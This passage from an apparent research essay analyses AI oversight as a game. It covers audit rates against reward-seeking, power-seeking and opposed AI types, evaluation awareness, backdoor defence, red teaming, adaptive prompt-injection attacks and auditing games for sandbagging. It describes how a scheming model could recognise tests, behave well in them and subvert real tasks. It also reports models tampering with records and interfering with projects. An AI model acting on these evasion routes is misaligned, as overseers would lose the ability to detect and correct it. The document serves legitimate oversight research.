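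The choice of reference model also affects the result, because even benign models make mistakes, some of which look like misbehaviour. If a benign model does something suspicious in 1 per cent of runs, the tests can't exclude, at the 10 per cent cutoff, dispositions that do so in up to about 3 per cent of runs, more than five times the earlier limit. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), the economists Levin and Williams argued more broadly in 2003 that robustness around a single reference model "may be somewhat illusory" because policymakers face much greater uncertainty about which model is right. An overseer who is unsure how a benign model behaves should repeat the calculation with several plausible reference models and keep any disposition that remains under at least one of them.

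### Situations missing from the tests

Context-dependent misalignment is a harder problem, because a disposition may misbehave only in situations that the tests leave out. In the workplace simulations described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with a project it objected to in 19 of 20 runs. A single run of that scenario would bring *p* for such a disposition down to about 2.5 per cent. But if no test includes the scenario, *p* is ½ however many runs the overseer carries out.

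The bound from 300 clean tests applies to the mix of situations in those tests, not to each kind of situation separately. If the overseer spreads 300 tests evenly over 30 kinds of situation, each kind gets only ten. Ten clean tests do not rule out dispositions that misbehave up to about 15 per cent of the time in that kind of situation.

The result also depends on how the overseer groups situations. An overseer who treats all the startup-founder runs as one situation, "the user hides wrongdoing", might miss whatever detail led GPT-5.5 to tamper with records in some runs and warn the investors in another.

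Navaie (2026) concludes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by restricting the inputs. A system that only sorts invoices handles far fewer kinds of situations than a general assistant, so tests can cover a larger share of them.

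Navaie also warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. It isn't if a benign model never misbehaves, because that model and a perfectly careful schemer would both pass every time. But if a benign model makes a suspicious mistake in 1 per cent of runs, it has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without one. A careful schemer that also avoided honest mistakes would be about 20 times as likely to produce that record. An unusually clean record might therefore deserve a closer look, though it could also mean that the model makes fewer mistakes than the overseer expected.

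### Whether models recognize tests

How much a clean record proves depends heavily on whether the model can tell a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the conversation served a real need or was meant to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

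Li and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript. A value of 0.5 means the model is guessing, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the same company's older models. The four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

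A model that tells tests from real tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 could recognize more than 89 per cent of tests. If it were cautious, it could recognize nearly all of them by treating many real tasks as tests too. It would pass up some real opportunities to misbehave but could still get through the tests. Suppose that the model scores how much each task looks like a test, that the scores for tests and real tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model misbehaves only on the tasks with the lowest scores. With an AUROC of 0.89, it could misbehave in about 21 per cent of real tasks while misbehaving in only 0.54 per cent of tests. With an AUROC of 0.76 and the same rate of misbehaviour in tests, it could misbehave in about 6 per cent of real tasks. These are rough conversions, but they suggest that even imperfect recognition can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean test record.

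These figures may be too pessimistic. The study prompted models to look for evaluations, and Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They did not measure whether models act on what they notice. Public benchmarks may also be easier to spot than a developer's private tests.

The upper limit holds only if the models answered honestly and the questions brought out what they could do. A schemer would have reason to hide its ability to recognize tests. A fixed set of questions that worked well for one model lowered another's measured AUROC by as much as 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions for each model separately.

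Which model wrote a transcript also biased the scores, accounting for about 11 per cent of their variation. Every judge rated deployment transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Replacing the last few messages with ones from the model under study did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model's tests with real transcripts from the same family of models. An overseer who used transcripts from other families could misjudge how recognizable the tests are.

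An overseer can't conclude that a model hasn't noticed a test just because the model doesn't mention one. Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested, and Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. But models that don't reason in writing before they answer said so less than 1 per cent of the time, and their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware.

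### Implanted behaviour and random triggers

Better tests can't solve the whole problem, because some implanted behaviours are provably undetectable by any efficient test under standard cryptographic assumptions. The overseer can still defend against some of these behaviours by assuming a weaker attacker.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study one such assumption in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and on almost no others. The defender sees the function and has to recognize the trigger when it arrives. The attacker's method must work for a trigger drawn at random, so the attacker can't pick whichever input is hardest to defend.

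When the trigger is random and the attacker cannot choose it, a simple defence is possible if a computer can learn the function from examples. The defender records the function's output on many random inputs and trains a copy on those records. The trigger is very unlikely to be among them, so the copy learns the original behaviour. The defender then runs both on each new input and treats a disagreement as a warning. The copy gets some inputs wrong, but a random trigger is unlikely to be one of them. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input where the copy makes the same mistake as the altered function, and the defender would see no disagreement.

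Christiano and colleagues show that with unlimited computing power, this kind of defence is exactly as hard as learning the function. With limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. But no efficient defence exists for functions complex enough for their workings to be disguised, even when the trigger is random. Large neural networks may well be that complex, although ordinary training does not necessarily disguise how they work.

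The work was partly motivated by an analogy with scheming. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the strength of this analogy limits what the results show. A schemer's trigger would be a real opportunity to gain power, not a random input, and a saboteur would choose a trigger deliberately. The random-trigger assumption is more plausible for an accidental quirk, so the results give an overseer little reason to remove schemers or implanted motivations from the set.

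The defence can still be useful even if it removes no dispositions from the set. It works when the trigger arrives, so an overseer could leave the disposition in the set and add the comparison to the commitment. For example, a system could hold back an action whenever the copy's output differs from its own, until a person has checked the action.

### What interpretability and training records add

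If a disposition never causes misbehaviour in tests, only another kind of evidence can bring its *p* below ½. One possible source is *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. Suppose a probe of the model's internal activity flags 50 per cent of models with a hidden harmful disposition and 5 per cent of benign ones. Its error rates, 50 and 5 per cent, average 27.5 per cent, so the disposition stays in the set at a cutoff of 10 per cent. The probe could remove it only if the two rates added up to less than 20 per cent.

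Those error rates are hard to estimate because researchers need models whose dispositions they already know. They can plant dispositions in models, but a probe that finds planted dispositions may still miss one that arose during ordinary training.

Current methods are better at detecting evaluation awareness than motivations. Li and colleagues cite work that used a simple linear probe to find signs of this awareness in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Other teams weakened or strengthened the related internal signals and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. A developer could make tests more informative by suppressing these signals. If this lowered the share of tests a model recognizes from 90 to 50 per cent, 300 clean runs would exclude dispositions that misbehave in more than about 1.1 per cent of real runs, instead of 5.4 per cent. The developer would also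 have to check that the suppression had not changed the model in other ways, since people will use the unaltered version. Outside testers often can't apply these methods because they have no access to the internals of closed models.

Records of where training data came from, who could change it and what the developer rewarded can show that some routes to an implanted motivation were much less likely. They can also show when a test became less trustworthy. If a model recognized 20 per cent of tests early in training and 80 per cent at the end, 300 clean runs would exclude misbehaviour rates above about 0.7 per cent for the early version but only above 2.7 per cent for the final one. The early result may not apply to the final version, because later training may have changed the model's motivations as well as its ability to recognize tests.

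Records are much less useful for distinguishing a schemer from a fitness-seeker or a benign model. All three may have done the same work for the same rewards, so the record would look the same no matter which of them training had produced.

### When to remove a disposition

The overseer can justifiably remove a disposition from the set if it would probably have shown up in the evidence, even allowing for situations the tests missed and tests the model recognized. Often the evidence only justifies keeping the disposition in the set with a lower rate of misbehaviour, which may still reduce the worst-case harm considerably. For example, 300 clean tests may rule out an AI that subverts every task but not one that subverts 1 task in 1,000.

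Evidence tends to rule out the milder types first. The honest test described earlier can expose a pure reward-seeker, but a schemer would decline the offer, as a benign model might. Ruling out the reward-seeker doesn't help the overseer in the original audit example, because the power-seeker alone determines the audit rate. It would help if the only penalty were withdrawal from use, because that penalty doesn't deter the reward-seeker. Before running a test, an overseer should therefore check whether a good result would change the rule or the robust value.

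The evidence should also come from more than one group, because an error shared by all of a developer's tests could lead the developer to remove the same dangerous disposition from every set it builds. In a small pilot, Navaie looked for independent checks of the main claim in ten alignment papers and found none. Only one person classified the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers with such checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

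A disposition's removal from the set should lapse when the model or its use changes, as a capability estimate should. If the model gets better at recognizing tests, another 300 clean runs on the same tests rule out fewer dispositions than the first 300 did. A new tool or a longer memory can create situations the original tests didn't cover, so the overseer has to return any disposition that might appear in them to the set until new tests rule it out.

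## What happens when the set is too broad?

An overseer who returns a disposition to the set whenever tests no longer rule it out may end up with a set so broad that no useful rule can defend against all of it. In the extreme case, the set contains an AI that gains exactly what the overseer loses. The robust value then equals the security value, and adding AIs with other motivations but the same abilities does not change the robust value.

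### An AI that wants the opposite

The proof is short. Take any rule *x*, and let *A*(*x*) be the actions that the AI could take under it.

1. The opposed AI's payoff from an action *a* is −*u*(*x*, *a*), so its best response is the action that leaves the overseer with the least.
2. Every other type with the same abilities chooses from the same actions. Whichever one it picks, the overseer gets at least that much.
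3. The opposed AI is therefore the worst type under *x*, and the overseer's worst payoff is the minimum of *u*(*x*, *a*) over the available actions.
4. This holds for every rule, so the best the overseer can do is choose the rule with the highest minimum:

*V*(*T*) = max over *x* in *X* of [ min over *a* in *A*(*x*) of *u*(*x*, *a*) ]

The right-hand side is the security value, which does not depend on the AI's motivation. How the opposed AI breaks ties doesn't matter to the overseer either, because two actions that are equally good for that AI are equally bad for the overseer.

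An overseer who has planned for this AI can add schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges with the same abilities to the set without lowering the payoff the overseer can guarantee. Incentives no longer help, because any reward that the AI would value reduces the overseer's payoff by exactly as much as the AI gains, so no bargain can benefit both. Abilities still matter, since they determine which actions are in *A*(*x*). If the types differ in ability, and the most capable can do everything the others can, the robust value is the security value against the most capable.

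In the audit example, the opposed AI gains 11 units from uncaught subversion compared with honest work, because the overseer's payoff falls from 1 to −10. It gains 1 unit even when it is caught, because the overseer has to throw the work away. In the earlier notation, *b* is 11 and *p* is −1, so *b*/(*b* + *p*) is 1.1. To deter this AI, *qd* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible even with perfect detection. The AI therefore subverts every task, and the overseer's average payoff is −10 + 7.5*q*. The best audit rate is 1, which yields −2.5. Not deploying the system yields 0, so the overseer should not deploy it, and the robust value of this third set is 0.

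Better detection would reduce the loss but wouldn't change that decision. If the overseer audits every task, its payoff is 10*d* − 10.5, which is −5.5 when *d* is 0.5 and −0.5 when *d* is 1. The payoff is negative even at *d* = 1 because an AI that never does honest work produces nothing to offset the resources spent on auditing.

None of the motivations that training seems likely to produce matches this description. A reward-seeker wants a high score, and a schemer wants power but may not care whether a company's invoices are in order. The closest match is an implanted motivation, since an attacker could give the AI sabotage as an end in itself. But in the audit example, an AI that isn't exactly opposed to the overseer can do as much harm as one that is, because the only actions are honesty and subversion. With *d* at 0.8, any type whose *b* is more than four times its *p* subverts every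 task at every audit rate.

In a real deployment, an undeterrable power-seeker might steal computing power but leave customer records alone, while an opposed AI would also destroy the records. An overseer who adds the opposed AI to the set as a stand-in for types that are hard to deter may therefore overstate the harm.

### Why small sets can be costly too

Removing the opposed AI from the set lets the overseer use incentives again, but a rule tuned closely to a few types of AI can fail badly if the overseer is slightly wrong about them. It can fail even if the overseer is right about their motives, because an AI may misjudge what the overseer has committed to. Muthukumar and Sahai prove this fragility in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* for games in which the leader (here, the overseer) has two actions.

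In one of their examples, the leader plays a certain action with probability *r*. The leader's payoff is *r* if *r* is at most ½ and −*r* if it is higher, because the follower then switches responses. The ideal commitment is *r* = ½, which gives a payoff of ½. But a follower who estimates *r* from an odd number of observations overestimates it half the time, so the leader's average payoff is 0. More observations don't solve this, since even a tiny overestimate makes the follower switch.

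The leader can fix this by committing to a point slightly inside the region where the follower responds as the leader wants. If the leader chooses an *r* of 0.4, a follower with 100 observations makes the wrong inference less than 2 per cent of the time, and the leader's payoff averages about 0.39. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that such commitments approach the ideal payoff as the number of observations grows. They also show that a leader can gain very little by misleading the follower about the commitment, which is another reason to make audit rates easy to verify.

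The same remedy works for the reward-seeker that has watched only 20 tasks. Against this AI, the overseer averages about −2.9 at the ideal audit rate of 0.25. At a rate of 0.5, the AI concludes that subversion is worthwhile only about 0.6 per cent of the time, and the overseer averages 0.71. The overseer may therefore need to audit at twice the ideal rate even when the set has a single, correctly identified member.

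An opposed AI does not create this problem. The leader's payoff is already based on the most harmful response, so a follower who misjudges the commitment can only do less harm. In another example from the paper, where the players' interests are exactly opposed, the leader's payoff rises from ½ to ¾ if the follower has seen only one past action.

A *mixed* commitment, which involves a lottery, carries a danger besides misjudgement, because the follower is usually indifferent between the response the leader wants and a harmful one. Bulinski and colleagues show that an optimal *pure* commitment, which involves no lottery, avoids this weakness for almost all payoffs.

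They also show that if the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −*W* and *W*, and *W* is large, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the possible loss is at most *g* is no more than a constant times *g*/*W*. So a mixed commitment usually comes with a substantial possible loss. The theorem doesn't establish that a follower would choose the harmful response, and the payoffs of a real deployment aren't drawn at random. But the audit rates of 0.25 and 0.9375 are mixed commitments with this weakness, while auditing every task and not deploying are both pure. At a rate of 1, the power-seeker strictly prefers honesty, though only by 0.2.

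### How strongly the overseer can induce honesty

That margin of 0.2 also determines how well the overseer can cope with an AI that chooses only approximately the best action. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* defines the *inducibility gap* as the largest Δ such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has some strategy that makes that action at least Δ better for the follower than any other.

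Suppose the follower might choose any action whose payoff is within *δ* of its best. If *δ* is smaller than Δ, and all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the leader loses at most *δ*/Δ compared with the ideal case. In the proof, the leader plays the ideal commitment with probability 1 − *δ*/Δ, and otherwise plays the strategy that most strongly favours the response the leader wants. That response then gives the follower at least *δ* more than any other, so the follower still chooses it.

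The overseer in the audit example only wants honesty, so what matters is the largest margin by which it can make honesty the better choice. It reaches that margin by auditing every task. The margin is 3 for the reward-seeker, 0.2 for the power-seeker and −3 for the opposed AI. With a *δ* of 0.1, full auditing therefore needs a weight of one half for the power-seeker and only 1/30 for the reward-seeker, which gives the higher audit rates found earlier. No weight is enough for the opposed AI, because the overseer can't make honesty its better choice.

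The leader's guaranteed payoff never rises as *δ* grows. Once *δ* exceeds every difference between the follower's payoffs, the leader has to allow for every action the follower could take, and the guarantee falls to the security value. An overseer who lists a single mild type of AI but allows it unlimited mistakes therefore gets the same guarantee as one who includes an opposed AI.

Planning for the security value from the start isn't a good substitute for choosing a realistic *δ*. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* gives a game, with payoffs from 0 to 1, in which the ideal commitment and the strategy with the highest minimum payoff both fall at least ¼ short of the best robust commitment. In the audit example, an overseer who planned for unlimited mistakes by the power-seeker would not deploy, and would give up the payoff of 0.5 that full auditing guarantees for any *δ* below 0.2.

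### The largest set with a workable rule

An overseer can find out how broad a set may become before no rule works. In a review of the subject, Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2022), in *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs*, start from a set *U* of possible errors and multiply it by a number *α* to make it larger or smaller. The *radius of robust feasibility* is the largest size for which some solution still satisfies every constraint:

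*ρ* = sup { *α* ≥ 0 : some decision satisfies the constraints for every error in *αU* }

In one example, a planner wants the smallest possible *x*² subject to *x* lying between 0 and 2. If the coefficients in those limits can be wrong by up to *α*, the values of *x* that are certain to satisfy them run from *α*/(1 − *α*) to (2 − *α*)/(1 + *α*). Only *x* = 1 remains at an *α* of ½, and nothing remains above that, so the radius, meaning the largest error the planner can protect against, is ½. Protection raises the minimum *x*² slowly at first. The minimum is 0 with no protection, ¼ at an *α* of ⅓ (two-thirds of the radius), and 1 at the full radius.

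In the audit example, not deploying always yields 0, so some rule always exists and the overseer first has to state a standard. Suppose the standard is that deploying must be better than not deploying. For a set that starts from the reward-seeker and allows errors of up to *w* in both *b* and *p*, the earlier ratio of (1 + *w*)/5 must not exceed the detection probability *d*, which is 0.8. The radius, the largest *w* that meets this condition, is 3, just enough to include the power-seeker. If *d* falls to 0.5, the radius shrinks to 1.5. If *d* stays at 0.8 and the overseer offers the earlier reward of *s* = 1, the radius grows to 3.8.

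The overseer's payoff falls steadily to 0.5 at the radius, and the robust value drops to 0 beyond it. Unlike the planner with the quadratic cost, the overseer cannot tell from rising costs that it is close to the limit.

A problem can also be feasible at every set size below the radius but infeasible at the radius itself, as *Radius of Robust Feasibility for Mixed-Integer Problems* (Liers, Schewe and Thürauf, 2022) notes. Here, feasibility at the radius depends on how the AI breaks ties. When *w* is exactly 3 and every task is audited, the hardest type is indifferent between honesty and subversion, so the set is infeasible if the AI breaks ties against the overseer.

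Decisions that allow no intermediate values can shrink the radius further. In an example by Liers and colleagues, requiring the decision to be a whole number reduces the radius from 4/9 to 1/4. An overseer who can only grant or refuse access to a tool may similarly find fewer sets workable.

One number can conceal which errors matter. Goberna, Jeyakumar and Li (2020), in *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs*, let each constraint have its own error size and describe every combination of sizes for which a solution exists. For the audit example, if the gain can be too low by *w₁* and the loss too high by *w₂*, a deterrent rule exists when

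*w₁* + 4*w₂* ≤ 15.

When the two errors are equal, this gives the radius of 3. But the overseer can tolerate underestimating the gain by up to 15 if it knows the loss exactly, and overestimating the loss by only 3.75 if it knows the gain exactly. It should therefore put more effort into learning how much the AI minds detection than how much it wants to succeed. For the opposed AI, the overseer underestimates the gain by 10 and overestimates the loss by 5, which makes the left-hand side 30, twice the limit of 15.

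*A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) points out two other weaknesses. The radius depends on a fixed shape for the set, which is restrictive, and it doesn't show how much worse the objective becomes for a solution that tolerates large errors. Liers and colleagues describe a method by Carrizosa and Nickel that addresses the second weakness. The decision maker sets the worst acceptable performance, then looks for the solution that can tolerate the largest errors while still meeting it. An overseer who requires a payoff of at least 0.7 can tolerate a *w* of 1.4, and one who accepts 0.5 can tolerate a *w* of 3, but neither can include in the set an AI that subverts everything.

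### Minimizing regret

If no rule meets the standard, the overseer can adopt a weaker standard and choose the rule whose largest regret across types is smallest. A rule's *regret* against a type is the best payoff the overseer could have got if it had known the type, minus the payoff it actually gets. Sinha cites several studies that apply regret to security games with uncertain payoffs.

This table shows the third set. The last row is a rule where the overseer gives the AI only some of the tasks and audits all of those.

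| Rule | Reward-seeker | Power-seeker | Opposed AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 25% of tasks | 0.875 | −8.125 | −8.125 | 8.66 |
| Audit 94% of tasks | 0.53 | 0.53 | −2.97 | 2.97 |
| Audit all tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Do not deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Use the AI for 29% of tasks, audit all of them | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.73 | 0.73 |

Not deploying has the best robust value, while the last rule has the lowest regret, because regret also counts never using a reward-seeker as a loss. An overseer who minimises regret therefore gets some benefit from an AI that turns out to be deterrable.

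But the choice depends on which mild types are in the set. If the overseer removes the reward-seeker, the share of tasks it gives to the AI falls from 29 to 18 per cent. If it instead adds an AI that is honest without any audits, the share rises to a third, and the loss to an opposed AI rises from 0.73 to 0.83. The overseer then accepts more harm from a hostile AI merely because the AI might be harmless. Regret is easy to manipulate, since nobody has to justify adding a harmless type. It also treats a missed benefit as being as bad as an equal loss, which is hard to accept when the loss might be irreversible.

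### Weaker guarantees outside a core set

Another response is to demand the full standard only for a core set of types and let the guarantee weaken gradually for types further away. This works well for rules that limit harm. In the ten-channel example, the overseer can promise a loss of at most 20 if the AI misuses no more than five channels, and allow up to 2 more units of loss for each additional channel. The budget Γ then marks the edge of the core, and the overseer still has a limit on the loss outside it.

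Deterrence fails abruptly. If the overseer audits every task, it gets 0.5 from every type with *w* up to 3, but −2.5 from a type just above that. This jump rules out any guarantee that the loss will grow in proportion to the distance from the core. An overseer who wants a gradual guarantee has to reduce the harm that subversion does when deterrence fails.

The overseer could also sort the types into tiers. It would require good performance against likely types, such as the reward-seeker and the power-seeker, but only limit losses against extreme ones, such as the opposed AI. If that limit is 1 unit per task, audits alone can't meet it, because the opposed AI causes a loss of 2.5 units even under full auditing.

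The overseer might therefore add an access limit that lowers the harm from uncaught subversion from 10 to 2 but also lowers the value of honest work from 1 to 0.8. If the AI's gains and losses stay the same, the required audit rate is still 0.9375. The overseer then gets 0.33 from each of the two likely types and −0.97 from the opposed AI, which meets both requirements.

Tiers give the overseer an option between treating an extreme type as a full member of the set and ignoring it. If the overseer wrongly classifies a common type as extreme, it loses at most the agreed limit. But it has to be able to tolerate that loss over the whole deployment. A loss of 0.97 on each of a million tasks adds up to nearly a million units, so the limit should apply to the total.

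### Rules that adapt

A rule that responds to what audits find can limit the total loss. Suppose the overseer audits at a rate of 0.9375, applies the shutdown rule described earlier, and checks each task before the next one starts. An AI that subverts every task then completes 1.33 tasks on average before the overseer stops it, and the overseer loses about 4 units in total. With an honest AI, the overseer gains that much back in eight tasks and gains about 531 units over 1,000 tasks.

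This makes deployment look far more attractive than the payoff of −2.97 per task did, but the calculation assumes that every task is equally important. If one of the 1,000 tasks could cause a loss of 10,000, a patient opponent could work honestly until that task arrived and then have a 25 per cent chance of success, for an average loss of about 2,500 from that task alone. The rule would also stop an honest AI after about 107 tasks on average if 1 per cent of audits mistook honest work for subversion.

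The overseer can also adapt by changing the rule as estimates of the AI improve. Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Variable-Sized Uncertainty and Inverse Problems in Robust Optimization*, treat the size of the uncertainty set as unknown and look for a collection of solutions that covers every possible size. In the audit example, the solution is to audit at a rate of (1 + *w*)/4, which rises from 0.25 to 1 as *w* goes from 0 to 3, and not to deploy if *w* exceeds 3. They also ask which sets would make an existing solution stop being robust. The rate of 0.9375, which the overseer chose for the two named types, remains robust up to a *w* of 2.75.

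Preparing these rules in advance helps the overseer respond quickly to bad news. Relaxing the rule after good news is riskier than tightening it after bad news, because a schemer has reason to build a clean record if it expects fewer audits in return. The overseer should relax the rule only on evidence that a schemer could not easily have produced. It can tighten the rule after any worrying evidence, since the worst outcome is some unnecessary auditing.

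### Reducing what the AI can reach, or not deploying it

Of these responses, only limits on access can raise the security value itself, because they remove actions from *A*(*x*). For example, limiting the AI to five of the ten channels makes even a set that includes the opposed AI feasible for an overseer who can tolerate a loss of 20.

Access limits make the AI less useful, so whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely the extreme types are. The access limit described above, which reduces harm from 10 to 2 and the value of honest work from 1 to 0.8, lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.2 per task if the AI is deterrable and raises it by 2 if the AI subverts everything. The limit is worthwhile on average if the chance of an AI that subverts everything is above about 9 per cent. For a bank that could lose everything through one bad transfer, the gain would be larger and the threshold lower.

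A capable system may find a way around an access limit, so an overseer who relies on one has to ask whether the AI could get past it, rather than whether it would want to. That is usually an improvement, since the overseer can test whether a barrier works without knowing why the AI might want to cross it.

If the overseer cannot reduce access far enough, it can decline to deploy the system. The value of 0 for this option in the audit example is an assumption. If the overseer's current method of doing the work lost 3 units per task, full auditing at −2.5 would be better, even against an opposed AI. A developer that withholds a model from customers but lets its staff use it has still deployed it internally, and shouldn't count that decision as worth 0.

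### Shrinking the set until a rule fits

The remaining response is to remove the types that cause the problem. An overseer who finds the third set infeasible could drop the opposed AI, which raises the robust value from 0 to 0.53. If that still seems too low, dropping the power-seeker as well raises it to 0.875. The objection is that this hides a danger instead of reducing it. The removals don't change the AI, and if it is a power-seeker, the overseer will actually average −8.125. The pressure to remove types is strong because somebody usually wants the system in use, and nuclear regulators face similar pressure over what plants can achieve.

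Defenders of a smaller set can reply that a standard nobody can meet doesn't help anyone decide. This is true of pass/fail standards. Against the opposed AI, audit rates of 0.25 and 1 both fail to make deployment worthwhile, even though the first loses 8.125 per task and the second loses 2.5. An overseer who has to deploy something and is told only that both fail has no basis for choosing between them, and might as well pick the lower rate to save on audits.

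The reply is weaker if the overseer compares payoffs, because the overseer can still rank every rule by its robust value and reach a decision not to deploy, though that decision may be unwelcome. The reply is therefore persuasive only where not deploying is impossible or would sacrifice a great deal. In those cases, the overseer can use regret, tiers or access limits to decide what to do without denying that the dangerous type exists.

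An overseer may still have good reason to exclude the opposed AI, such as records showing that nobody had the access needed to implant a motivation. Such reasons would be just as good if a rule could easily cover the opposed AI, whereas the lack of such a rule is no evidence about what the AI wants. Fixing a payoff in advance, as Carrizosa and Nickel suggest, is legitimate for the same reason, provided the overseer treats the resulting set as a finding. If a payoff of 0.7 allows a *w* of only 1.4 and the evidence can't exclude a power-seeker, the overseer has learned that it can't guarantee 0.7.

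It should also record each excluded type, with the chosen rule's payoff against it. For the rule that audits 94 per cent of tasks, the record would show 0.53 for the two types in the set and −2.97 for an AI that no audit deters. With those payoffs, and without a shutdown rule, deployment is worthwhile on average only if the chance of an undeterrable AI is below about 15 per cent. Others can then use the test results and training records to check whether the chance is that low, which they could not do if the type had been left off the list.

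## Can a red team stand in for the worst case?

In the audit example, the overseer can calculate its payoff against an excluded type because the AI has only two actions, honesty and subversion. A real AI agent can write any code and send any message, so nobody can list all its actions and work out which would do the most harm. Developers therefore often assign people or models to play the adversary, as a *red team*, and treat the worst attack the team finds as the worst case.

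### A lower limit on the harm

Let *R*(*x*) be the attacks that the team tries under rule *x*, and let *A*(*x*), as before, be every action the AI could take. If the AI could do whatever the team did, then

min over *a* in *R*(*x*) of *u*(*x*, *a*) ≥ min over *a* in *A*(*x*) of *u*(*x*, *a*)

The left-hand side is the overseer's payoff under the worst attack the team found, and the right-hand side is its payoff under the worst possible attack. The team searches only part of *A*(*x*), so the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds and may be much worse.

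A red team needs only one successful attack to show that an oversight rule is inadequate, but it cannot show that the rule is adequate, however many of its attacks fail. Suppose the overseer in the ten-channel example can tolerate a loss of 20. If a red team misuses three channels at once, the loss is 16, so the worst possible loss is at least 16 but could still be 30. If the team misuses six channels, the loss is 22, and the overseer knows that its rule can fail.

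The overseer may care more about what its own AI would do than about the worst possible attack. The test is then conservative if the team finds an attack at least as harmful as the one the AI would choose. The overseer can count on this only if the team is at least as capable as the AI, knows at least as much about the oversight, and tries at least as hard to do harm.

In the earlier case, audits catch four methods of sabotage but never a fifth. A red team that tries three of the five methods at random has a 40 per cent chance of missing the fifth, and would then report that audits catch everything. The overseer would take *d* to be 1 and audit 75 per cent of tasks, which should deter even the power-seeker. But a power-seeker that knew the fifth method would subvert every task, and the overseer's average payoff would be about −10.4.

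A red team can also overstate the danger by finding attacks that the overseer's own AI would have no reason to carry out. An opposed AI in the set can overstate it in the same way.

### What different teams sample

| Who plays the adversary | Part of the set it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A team told to do as much harm as possible | The opposed AI, with the team's abilities | Attacks the team can't devise, and the effect of rewards and penalties |
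| A team limited to the model's abilities | Types with the model's measured abilities | Abilities that earlier tests missed |
| A model trained to have a bad motivation | One disposition in one model | Motivations nobody thought to plant |

A team told to do maximal harm is useful for testing access limits and monitors. It can estimate *d* and the damage from uncaught subversion, but not an AI's gain *b* from subversion or its loss *p* from detection. A tester who gets caught doesn't lose what the AI would lose, so the exercise can't show whether a bad mark or withdrawal from use would deter the AI.

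Limiting a red team to the model's estimated abilities makes the test more realistic, but any error in the estimate carries over into the result. People also find it hard to set aside skills that the model lacks. The simplest solution is to let the model play the adversary, as Google DeepMind did in its stealth tests. But this brings back the problem of sandbagging, since a scheming model may attack badly on purpose.

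Researchers can train a model to have a particular motivation, then check whether the overseer's tests expose it. They could also vary a penalty and measure whether it deters the model. The experiments described below tested detection but not deterrence.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Research on outsiders who try to manipulate language models shows most clearly how misleading a weak attack can be. Some want a model to give harmful answers, and others hide instructions in material it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attacks. Developers had often evaluated these defences against fixed collections of known attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

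Nasr and colleagues instead used attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power. These attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence, fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 per cent. The most resistant of four filters that screen for malicious text still let through 71 per cent of attacks.

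If the overseer's audits were equally fragile, a test with fixed attacks would give a *d* of 0.98 when the true value was 0.04. No audit rate would then deter even the reward-seeker, because deterring it requires a *d* of at least 0.2.

The study also shows the separate effects of ability and information. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 people collectively succeeded every time. Against a defence that relied partly on secrecy, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when given no information about how the defence worked and 95 per cent when given full information. A red team that lacks information the AI could obtain may therefore underestimate the danger.

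These rates don't apply directly to an AI that subverts its own overseer. Many of the attackers could try again after each failure and learn from the response. Under the shutdown rule described earlier, an AI may get only one detected attempt, so it has less chance to adapt. But it could still prepare by studying documentation of its oversight, and any undetected failures would give it practice.

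### Models with planted motivations

In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to behave badly and another investigates it without knowing what the first did. The organizers know the right answer, so they can measure how often the investigators miss it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how it was rewarded.

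An investigator also has to recognize harmless models, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included benign models that could mislead the investigators. In this game, run at the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some ability tests by at least 10 percentage points unless a hidden cue was present. The other three were benign, but two of these had distracting habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

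The investigators had 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them. They classified only one correctly and flagged all three benign models as suspicious. The only model they judged fit for deployment was in fact underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

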